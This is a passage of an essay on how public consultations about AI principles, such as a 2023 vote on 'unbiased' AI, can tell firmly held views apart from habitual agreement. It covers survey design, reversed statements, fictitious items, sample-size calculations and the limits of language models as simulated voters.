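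In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), users of language models mostly described bias as stereotyping, especially about gender, partly because the study was about gender. Other people worry about political slant. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) notes that in everyday speech "bias" can also mean a harmless preference, as when someone responds to a compliment on their haircut by calling the other person "a bit biased". A voter who wants AI to be unbiased in this sense may only want a chatbot without favourites.

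Some people can't tell whether they have experienced AI bias. In a survey of 100 students for *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89 per cent agreed that AI can be biased. Asked whether they had personally experienced it, 41 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 37 per cent were unsure. The unsure students may have been unclear about what counts as bias. But they may also have understood the problem well, since a job applicant rejected by a hiring program can't see how it treated everyone else. With 100 respondents, the figures are rough.

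The difficulty remains when people judge actual answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI responses on 20 disputed issues. Some responses argued for one side, and others gave a short paragraph to each. People who read a response arguing for their own side were about as likely to call it fair as people who read a balanced one, with a difference of at most 2 per cent on average. Ratings of bias, fairness and general approval were also closely correlated. People who call an answer unbiased seem to mean partly that they like it.

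People also mean different things by "AI". *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and grouped the more than 12,000 answers into 20 metaphors. In a small poll of 500 Americans by the newsletter Second Raven, reported in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, 62 per cent of those thinking only of effects on individuals agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 31 per cent of those who had considered society. The two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a person picturing a hiring program and a person picturing a homework helper would probably want different things from an unbiased AI. The 2023 invitation mentioned a chatbot, which must have narrowed the range of things people pictured.

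### What it takes to track a view

A training rule tracks people's view if a different view would have led to a different rule. A vote on a principle can make this possible only if voters have a view before they read the statement. Otherwise, their answers may come from its wording. The view must also last through the model's later training and use. Finally, it must favour one reading of the principle over another, or the developer can't use it to choose between them.

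Someone who has disliked prejudice for decades meets the first two conditions but may fail the third. A person who read last week that chatbots favour one party may want something quite definite, but may have forgotten it by next month. Given the evidence on shared values, most people's agreement that AI should be unbiased probably rests on long-held, stable values. The third condition is harder to meet, and the votes can't show who meets it.

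A developer can write a reliable rule even if none of this holds. It could define bias as stereotyping, train a grader to apply that definition consistently, and confirm on BBQ that the model improved. The results would be reliable, but they would track the developer's definition. If every participant in 2023 had been thinking of party politics, the team could still have received the same statements, written the same principles and reported the same BBQ scores.

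Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, but they asked it whether it agreed with one of the public's principles, which was not to provide information without high confidence in its validity. The model agreed that accuracy should be a high priority, then warned that withholding or qualifying information "simply due to lower confidence" could limit transparency. The team recorded this as agreement, although the model argued against the rule in the second half of its reply.

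Tests of political neutrality have a similar weakness. Stray and colleagues complain that AI companies' tests check only for a liberal or conservative slant and don't rigorously define terms such as "bias" and "neutral". *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that political neutrality is not well defined and that political bias therefore can't be either. That seems too strong, because one can define neutrality and test for it, as Stray and colleagues do. But several definitions are possible, and someone has to choose among them.

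### The case for a thin agreement

A vote for "unbiased" can be useful even if voters agree only on the word, because some behaviour is biased under every reading of it. A chatbot that secretly favoured whichever party had paid its developer would offend voters who want equal treatment, voters who want both sides and voters who want facts. No sensible person would defend such a chatbot in public, but a company or a government might privately want one, and a published rule with 91 per cent support would make it harder to build.

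The vagueness may also be useful. Legislators require "reasonable care" and leave courts to decide what that means for a surgeon or a lorry driver, because nobody could list every case in advance. Most people don't have the time or the wish to decide how a chatbot should discuss tariffs, and may be happy to set the aim and leave the details to specialists. There is some sign that even votes cast with little thought had an effect, since the public's principles stressed objectivity more than Anthropic's did, and the model trained on them answered the question about the moon landing.

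The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people with opposed moral theories can often agree when they set the theories aside. One person may want an unbiased chatbot because God made everyone equal, and another because bias is bad for business. If they had to agree on the reason first, they might never agree on the rule. Sunstein thought that leaving the reasons unstated lets people who disagree deeply live together with respect and leaves room for their views to develop.

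Sunstein's argument, however, mainly concerned agreement on particular cases. Judges with different philosophies can agree that a plaintiff should win, and on a narrow ground for the decision. He recognised that people can also agree on a principle but not on its applications, as when they favour racial equality but divide over affirmative action, and that those who apply the principle must then decide much of what it requires. Agreement that AI should be unbiased is of this second kind, because people share the principle but disagree about particular verdicts.

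Stray and colleagues found agreement of the kind Sunstein valued most. They define a neutral response as

$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}}\,|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the average approval of a response $y$ on each side of an issue, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of responses that can't gain approval on one side without losing it on the other. Approval runs from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". The balanced responses averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side, compared with about 0.75 for a response arguing for the reader's own side. On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both.

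People rated these responses by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so some of the approval may come from a habit of agreeing. Even responses arguing for the opposite side averaged 0.47 and 0.48, close to the neutral midpoint. Balance was also less popular on some subjects. Conservatives' approval of the balanced response on abortion was 26 per cent lower than their approval of one on their side, and a participant who read a balanced response about school vouchers objected that there were not two sides to consider. Even so, people who disagreed about a policy largely accepted the same answer about it, which gives a developer more specific guidance than their agreement that AI should be "unbiased".

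The comparison with reasonable care also has limits. Courts explain their decisions, higher courts can overrule them, and legislators can rewrite the law. The 2023 consultation invited participants to help pick rules but did not ask whether they wanted someone else to interpret those rules. A grader model did much of the interpreting when it compared responses, after the participants' part had ended.

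### What a developer may claim

Anthropic wrote that its method "increases representation, accountability, and transparency". The transparency claim is well founded, because the team published the votes, the merged statements and both constitutions. Representation improved in part, since the training included the public's concern with objectivity and accessibility. The accountability claim is harder to support, because participants had no later vote on how the model behaved.

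Huang and colleagues are more cautious. They write that they take seriously the responsibility of potentially invoking democratic legitimacy, and they avoid strong claims that their participants represent the will of the American public. But they call the broad consensus crucial to the legitimacy of such efforts. They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that a fair way of choosing principles should not give any party an arbitrary advantage. The process was partly fair because each participant had an equal vote, but the team decided how to merge the statements, how to phrase them as instructions and which tests to run. The team therefore had far more influence over what "unbiased" came to mean than any of the 1,002 voters.

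OpenAI divided the work differently in 2025. It had already written the rules in its Model Spec, and participants judged specific answers. One line says that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which OpenAI admits people could interpret in many ways. Rankings of actual answers can help choose between those interpretations. OpenAI still made the final decisions, because its internal reviewers knew what it calls the "gold-standard intended interpretation" and set aside some proposals on grounds of principle or feasibility. It lists legitimacy among its concerns, particularly for a process with many automated steps.

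Governments have the same problem with the word. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Stray and colleagues report that companies responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. An elected government has more authority than an online vote, but its requirement also leaves companies to decide what counts as neutral. *AI's Political Architecture*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, concludes that until better tools exist, technology executives will in effect decide the ideological direction of these models.

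After a vote like the one in 2023, a developer can fairly claim that most participants approved of an unbiased AI, that several raised the subject themselves, and that open partisanship would go against what they asked for. But it can't claim that the public chose a model that declines political survey questions, or one that treats everyone identically instead of compensating for past discrimination. Those are the developer's decisions, and if it says so and gives its reasons, people who disagree will know to direct their objections to the developer.

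## How should a consultation separate held views from habitual agreement?

A developer could claim more than general approval if its consultation also collected evidence of what people meant by their answers and how firmly they held those views. Survey researchers have methods for this, but each detects one kind of empty agreement and misses others, and most can give misleading results if used carelessly.

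### Before anyone votes

The easiest step is to read the statements and check whether a sensible person could defend the opposite of each one. Statements without a defensible opposite, such as "always do the right thing", go on a separate list. The developer can still adopt them, but it shouldn't cite a vote as the reason. Checking the 275 statements from 2023 would take about nine hours at two minutes each. This check is the main defence against agreeable wording, which most of the later steps can't detect.

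The readers may lack imagination and set aside a rule that many people would oppose. Several readers with different politics should therefore work separately, and a statement should stay in the vote if any of them can defend its opposite. The team can also leave in five or six statements whose opposites no reader could defend. If a fifth of voters reject one of them, the readers missed an opposing view.

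For the statements that matter most, the team can replace "agree" and "disagree" with options that name the competing behaviours. "AI should be unbiased" might become:

*A user asks a chatbot whether rich people should pay more tax. What should the chatbot do?*

- *Give the main arguments on each side, without saying which it finds stronger*
- *Give the main arguments on each side, and say which it finds stronger*
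- *Say that it doesn't discuss political questions*
- *I have no view on this*

A person who wants an unbiased chatbot could choose any of the first three options. The options leave out words such as "fair" and "balanced". Adding "follow the evidence" to the second would have made its wording more appealing again, and "refuse to answer" would have made the third sound rude. All three are respectable, so voters also have little reason to hide what they think.

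This format gives respondents no statement to agree with out of habit. People without a view can still tick the first option, so the software should show the three behaviours in random order to spread such answers evenly. The main drawback is that a concrete question covers fewer situations. Answers about tax may not hold for abortion, so each principle needs two or three cases. The question above also deals only with political slant. Fairness between people needs a separate question, such as whether a program that ranks job applicants should ignore their sex or give extra weight to women in a trade that has employed few women. If the team leaves out the behaviour that most people want, the results will show a preference for something else.

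Cruz and colleagues recommend a simpler version, used in the 2020 American National Election Study, that shows people a claim and its opposite and asks which is more likely to be true. For a rule, it would ask which of the two they prefer.

A team that wants to keep the agree/disagree format, perhaps because Polis depends on it, can show reversed statements to a random half of the participants. This detects people who would agree with either version. The reversed statement should describe a behaviour and not just add "not", because anyone who disagrees with "AI should not be unbiased" has to work through three negatives. For "The AI should cite its sources when possible", a workable reversal is "The AI should leave out its sources unless the user asks for them." Questions that begin "Don't you agree" cause similar trouble because it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement (Braun,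 2025, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*).

Reversed statements double the number of votes needed, and a badly written opposite produces a gap that has nothing to do with habitual agreement. People who are merely drawn to an attractive word also count as holding the view under this method, so it can't replace the first reading.

### During the vote

When a voter passes on a statement, the software could ask whether they have never thought about the matter, see good points on both sides, or don't understand the statement. Passes seem to have been fairly rare in 2023, so each participant would need only a few extra clicks. The answers would identify badly written statements and people who know they have no view, but not people who made up a view on the spot.

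An invented rule can help account for people who vote without holding a view. Suppose that 1,000 participants see "AI systems should comply with the Harwick Standard", which doesn't exist, and that 500 pass, 400 agree and 100 disagree. Nobody can have held a view on this rule beforehand, so the team learns that people without a view pass about half the time and agree four times in five when they take a side. Normally the team can't see either rate in the votes, and it needs both to put an upper limit on how many people without a view are behind a given level of agreement.

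Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2020), in *Using Fictitious Issues to Investigate Cognitive Processes in Surveys*, ran such a check in a German online panel. They asked 1,288 people whether they saw 14 institutions positively or negatively. Six of the institutions, including a "World Space Agency" and a "Coastal Aid Agency", were invented. Between 23 and 74 per cent gave an opinion, depending on the institution. The researchers also timed the answers, reasoning that people who answered quickly were probably choosing at random, while those who answered slowly were trying to work out what the institution might be. They found signs of both among different respondents.

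The wide range suggests that the name matters a good deal, so the 80 per cent in the example above would apply to dull technical rules and not to "AI should be unbiased". The team should not delete everyone who answers the fictitious item. The abstract of *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that Britons who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on non-existent issues, so deleting everyone who answers could remove some of the most engaged participants. It is safer to compare their votes on real statements with everyone else's.

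Asking about an invented rule also deceives people who came to help. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) bars members from misleading participants unnecessarily. One or two invented rules are probably defensible if the team explains them at the end, as Andersen and colleagues did.

A short open question shows what respondents had in mind. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) tested two ways of asking such a question. It asked 2,243 Americans closed questions about immigration and tariffs. Some then had to explain their position, some talked to an AI interviewer that could ask follow-up questions, and some answered only the closed questions.

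Judging by the median pay rates, the fixed question took about a minute per issue and the AI interview nearly three. With the AI interviewer, people wrote more than twice as many words and gave about 0.7 more reasons per issue, and they were about as satisfied as without it. But the interview also changed opinions. When the researchers repeated the closed questions later in the same survey, people who had answered first and then talked to the AI were more likely to change their answers than people who had never been asked for reasons, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. Their answers also became slightly more extreme. The fixed question had a similar but smaller effect. A consultation should therefore record the vote before asking for reasons, and put the open question to only some of the participants.

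The team also has to count people's reasons accurately. When Austin and colleagues had a language model summarise why people supported legal status for undocumented immigrants, the model called family concerns a common reason and a clean criminal record a moderately common one. But 14 per cent had mentioned family concerns and 49 per cent a clean record. Labelling the answers one at a time was much more accurate, with about 1 per cent of a checked sample clearly wrong.

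Studies from 2026 also report fairly positive results for AI interviewers. *Can AI interview?* (2026) found that they kept chat interviews on topic as consistently as trained people did and gathered more material per minute. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), participants spoke nearly twice as long to an AI interviewer as in an interview with fixed questions. Most respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) said the conversation captured their views much better than a standard survey, although many would still prefer the survey next time.

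Fluent answers don't prove that the views existed before the interview. In the AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI interviewer may signal approval through its wording or tone, and that interviews adapted to each person are harder to compare. The risk of signalling approval seems worse if a developer's own chatbot does the interviewing, since its training already reflects some idea of what "unbiased" means. For most consultations, one fixed question ("What did you have in mind when you answered?") is probably enough.

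The best evidence that people hold a view is the same answer weeks later. A team can invite some of the participants back after three or four weeks and repeat the questions with named behaviours. If a share $h$ of people always repeat their choice, and everyone else picks one of three options at random, the share who give the same answer twice is

$R=h+\dfrac{1-h}{3}$

If 70 per cent repeat their answer, $h$ is 0.55. Holders sometimes choose the wrong option by mistake, which makes this estimate too low, but non-holders may find the same option attractive twice, which makes it too high. People who return for a second interview are also likely to be more conscientious than those who don't. The team can roughly estimate how often holders choose the wrong option by repeating a question within the first session, as Jenke and King did.

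### Counting the votes

A consultation should first report the share of passes alongside the shares who agreed and disagreed. According to The Computational Democracy Project, a Polis export leaves a statement blank if the participant never voted on it. Software that turns blanks into zeros, the code for a pass, would count these missing votes as passes. In a vote like the one in 2023, this would affect about 86 per cent of the cells.

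A team may also want to correct for how readily each person agrees. The export lists everybody's number of agrees, so it is easy to give less weight to a participant who agreed with 34 of her 38 statements when other people agreed with about 27 of the same ones. But she may simply have liked more of them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a model of survey answers that makes the problem clear:

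$x=m+k(\theta-m)+b+\varepsilon$

Here $x$ is a person's answer, $m$ the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ the person's view, $b$ their tendency to say yes, and $\varepsilon$ random error. The sign $k$ is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. If every statement is ordinary, $\theta$ and $b$ always appear added together, so we can't remove the habit without also removing real agreement.

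When a consultation includes reversed statements, a view moves a person's answers to ordinary and reversed statements in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing raises both. Agreeing scores 1 and disagreeing scores −1, so that $m$ is 0, and $F$ and $R$ are a person's average scores on ordinary and reversed statements. The view is then $(F-R)/2$ and the habit is $(F+R)/2$. Someone who averages 0.8 on ordinary statements and −0.2 on reversed ones scores 0.5 for the view and 0.3 for the habit.

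The model assumes that the statements measure one thing, so the correction makes most sense within a single subject such as privacy. The correction may also be small. In personality data from 20,993 people, Meyer and colleagues attributed only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people to habitual agreement. If votes on AI rules are similar, a crude correction that uses only ordinary statements would mostly remove real differences of opinion.

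Once the team has responses to both versions, it can rank statements by held support, which is the percentage who agree with the original minus the percentage who agree with its opposite. Suppose 92 per cent of one group agree that AI should never give information unless very confident, but 40 per cent of the other group agree that it should give uncertain information with a warning. For a second pair of statements, 86 per cent agree that AI should cite its sources and 10 per cent agree that it should leave them out. The confidence rule ranks first on raw agreement, but the sources rule ranks first on held support, by 76 points to 52.

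These differences are less precise than a single percentage. With 200 people per wording, each has a margin of error of roughly six to eight points, so items with similar differences should count as tied. Polis protects small groups, and the team can do the same by calculating the difference within each opinion group and ranking items by their lowest one. Multiplying the differences would not work, because two negative differences give a positive product.

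Finally, the team should repeat the selection under other rules. Replacing the 2023 cut-off of 0.723 with 0.65 or 0.80, which correspond to about 81 and 89 per cent agreement in each of two groups, takes only computer time. The team can also draw many random samples from its participants, with replacement, and record how often each statement makes the list. The case for including a statement is much weaker if it makes the list in 55 per cent of the samples than if it does so in all of them. But every repeat uses the same wording and the same voters, so a statement that was selected because of an agreeable word will still be selected.

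### One design in numbers

Suppose that a Polis vote has produced a shortlist of 30 statements, and the team wants to know which of them depend on habitual agreement. It recruits new participants and shows them either a statement or its opposite. If 90 per cent agree with the original but only 80 per cent disagree with the opposite, the team wants to notice. The usual approximation for the number of people needed per wording is

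$n=\dfrac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size. With 0.90 and 0.80, $n$ is 196, or about 200.

| Agree with the original | Disagree with the opposite | People per wording | Votes for 30 statements |
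|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 59 | about 3,500 |
| 90% | 80% | 196 | about 11,800 |
| 95% | 90% | 431 | about 25,900 |
| 90% | 85% | 682 | about 40,900 |

Detecting a five-point gap, the average on the better of Cruz and colleagues' panels, would take more votes for 30 statements than the whole 2023 experiment collected for 275. Splitting the 2023 votes between wordings would not have helped much, because with about 70 votes per wording, even a ten-point gap would be missed about six times in ten.

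The version with named behaviours brings each statement to three forms. At 200 people per form, 30 statements need 18,000 answers, which 900 people can supply by answering 20 questions each. Nobody should see two forms of the same statement. If the team pays each person $3, as Austin and colleagues did for sessions with a median length of up to about 14 minutes, the cost is $2,700 before the survey company's fees.

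To get 300 second interviews, the team should invite about 400 people, assuming they return at the same rate as the control group for Meta's forum, 74 per cent of whom completed the second survey. Each of the 300 will have answered six or seven questions with named behaviours, so each of the 30 statements will have about 67 repeated answers and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This is enough to distinguish a statement on which 80 per cent repeat their choice from one on which half do, but not to rank all 30.

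Thirty tests at the 5 per cent level will produce one or two false alarms on average, so the team should retest a surprising gap before dropping a statement. Getting 200 people per wording in each of two opinion groups would take at least 1,800 participants instead of 900.

### Language models as stand-ins for voters

A language model could answer both versions of all 30 statements a thousand times in an afternoon. According to *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), venture-funded firms already sell "synthetic audiences", simulated respondents that are supposed to predict how the public will react to a proposal. To do that, the simulated respondents would have to reproduce people's habit of agreeing.

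Braun tested five models on nine tasks in English, German and Polish, mostly by changing how a question offered the same two answers. A model might have to say whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", or answer yes or no to whether it was valid. People would be expected to answer "valid" more often in the second form, but in English the models did so less often. GPT-4o chose the negative answer 37 per cent of the time in the neutral form and 63 per cent in the yes/no form. When Braun asked whether the models disagreed, four of the five again said "no" more often, although "no" now meant the opposite, so they seemed to favour the word "no" rather than disagreement.

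A simulated consultation could then understate the agreement that real people would express. But Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, used only legal texts, and asked questions that had right answers, unlike questions about values. The models he tested are also old.

Later work suggests that there is no general rule. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the workplace questionnaires the employees had answered. Twenty-nine of the models agreed more readily than the employees regardless of content, though usually only slightly. The models also avoided the ends of the scale, so they would show fewer strong opinions than people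 do. The average of all 37 models' answers resembled the human data less than any single model's answers did.

Meyer and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 56 models and attributed 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between them to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale. Some models favoured the high end and others the low end, and five gave the same answer to every question. A team that used a model to simulate its voters could get more or less consensus by changing the model, and no single correction would work for every model.

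Simulation also does badly on subjects like AI principles. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 American adults. The simulation came close on the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a similar conclusion from a study with 996 human participants. Both studies come from companies that sell access to human respondents and so have an interest in the result, but it agrees with the independent work.

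Models can still help before the vote, for example by finding instructions that make no sense or options that overlap. Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated answers useful for such tests and riskiest as a replacement for people. AAPOR's code requires researchers to label AI-generated cases and bars them from using words like "poll" and "survey" for data that AI created.

### What to publish

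AAPOR's code requires members to disclose the exact wording, how they recruited people, and what quality checks they made. It also expects them to share anonymised data on request, though they may wait up to a year. AI developers aren't bound by it, but it is a good basis for a list. A consultation on AI rules should publish:

- every statement as participants saw it, including the reversed versions, and every statement that moderators removed or reworded, with the reason
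- the invitation, the instructions and any questions that came earlier
- where the participants came from, what they were paid, who could take part, and how many people the team excluded and why
- the numbers who agreed, disagreed, passed and never saw each statement, in each opinion group
- agreement with both versions of each tested statement, the results for any invented rule, and the share who gave the same answer in the second interview
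- the rule for selecting statements, whether the team fixed it before seeing the votes, and which statements would enter or leave under other cut-offs
- the training instruction made from each statement, printed beside the original
- any use of AI to write questions, conduct interviews, sort answers or generate responses, and how people checked its work
- the individual votes, without anything that could identify a voter
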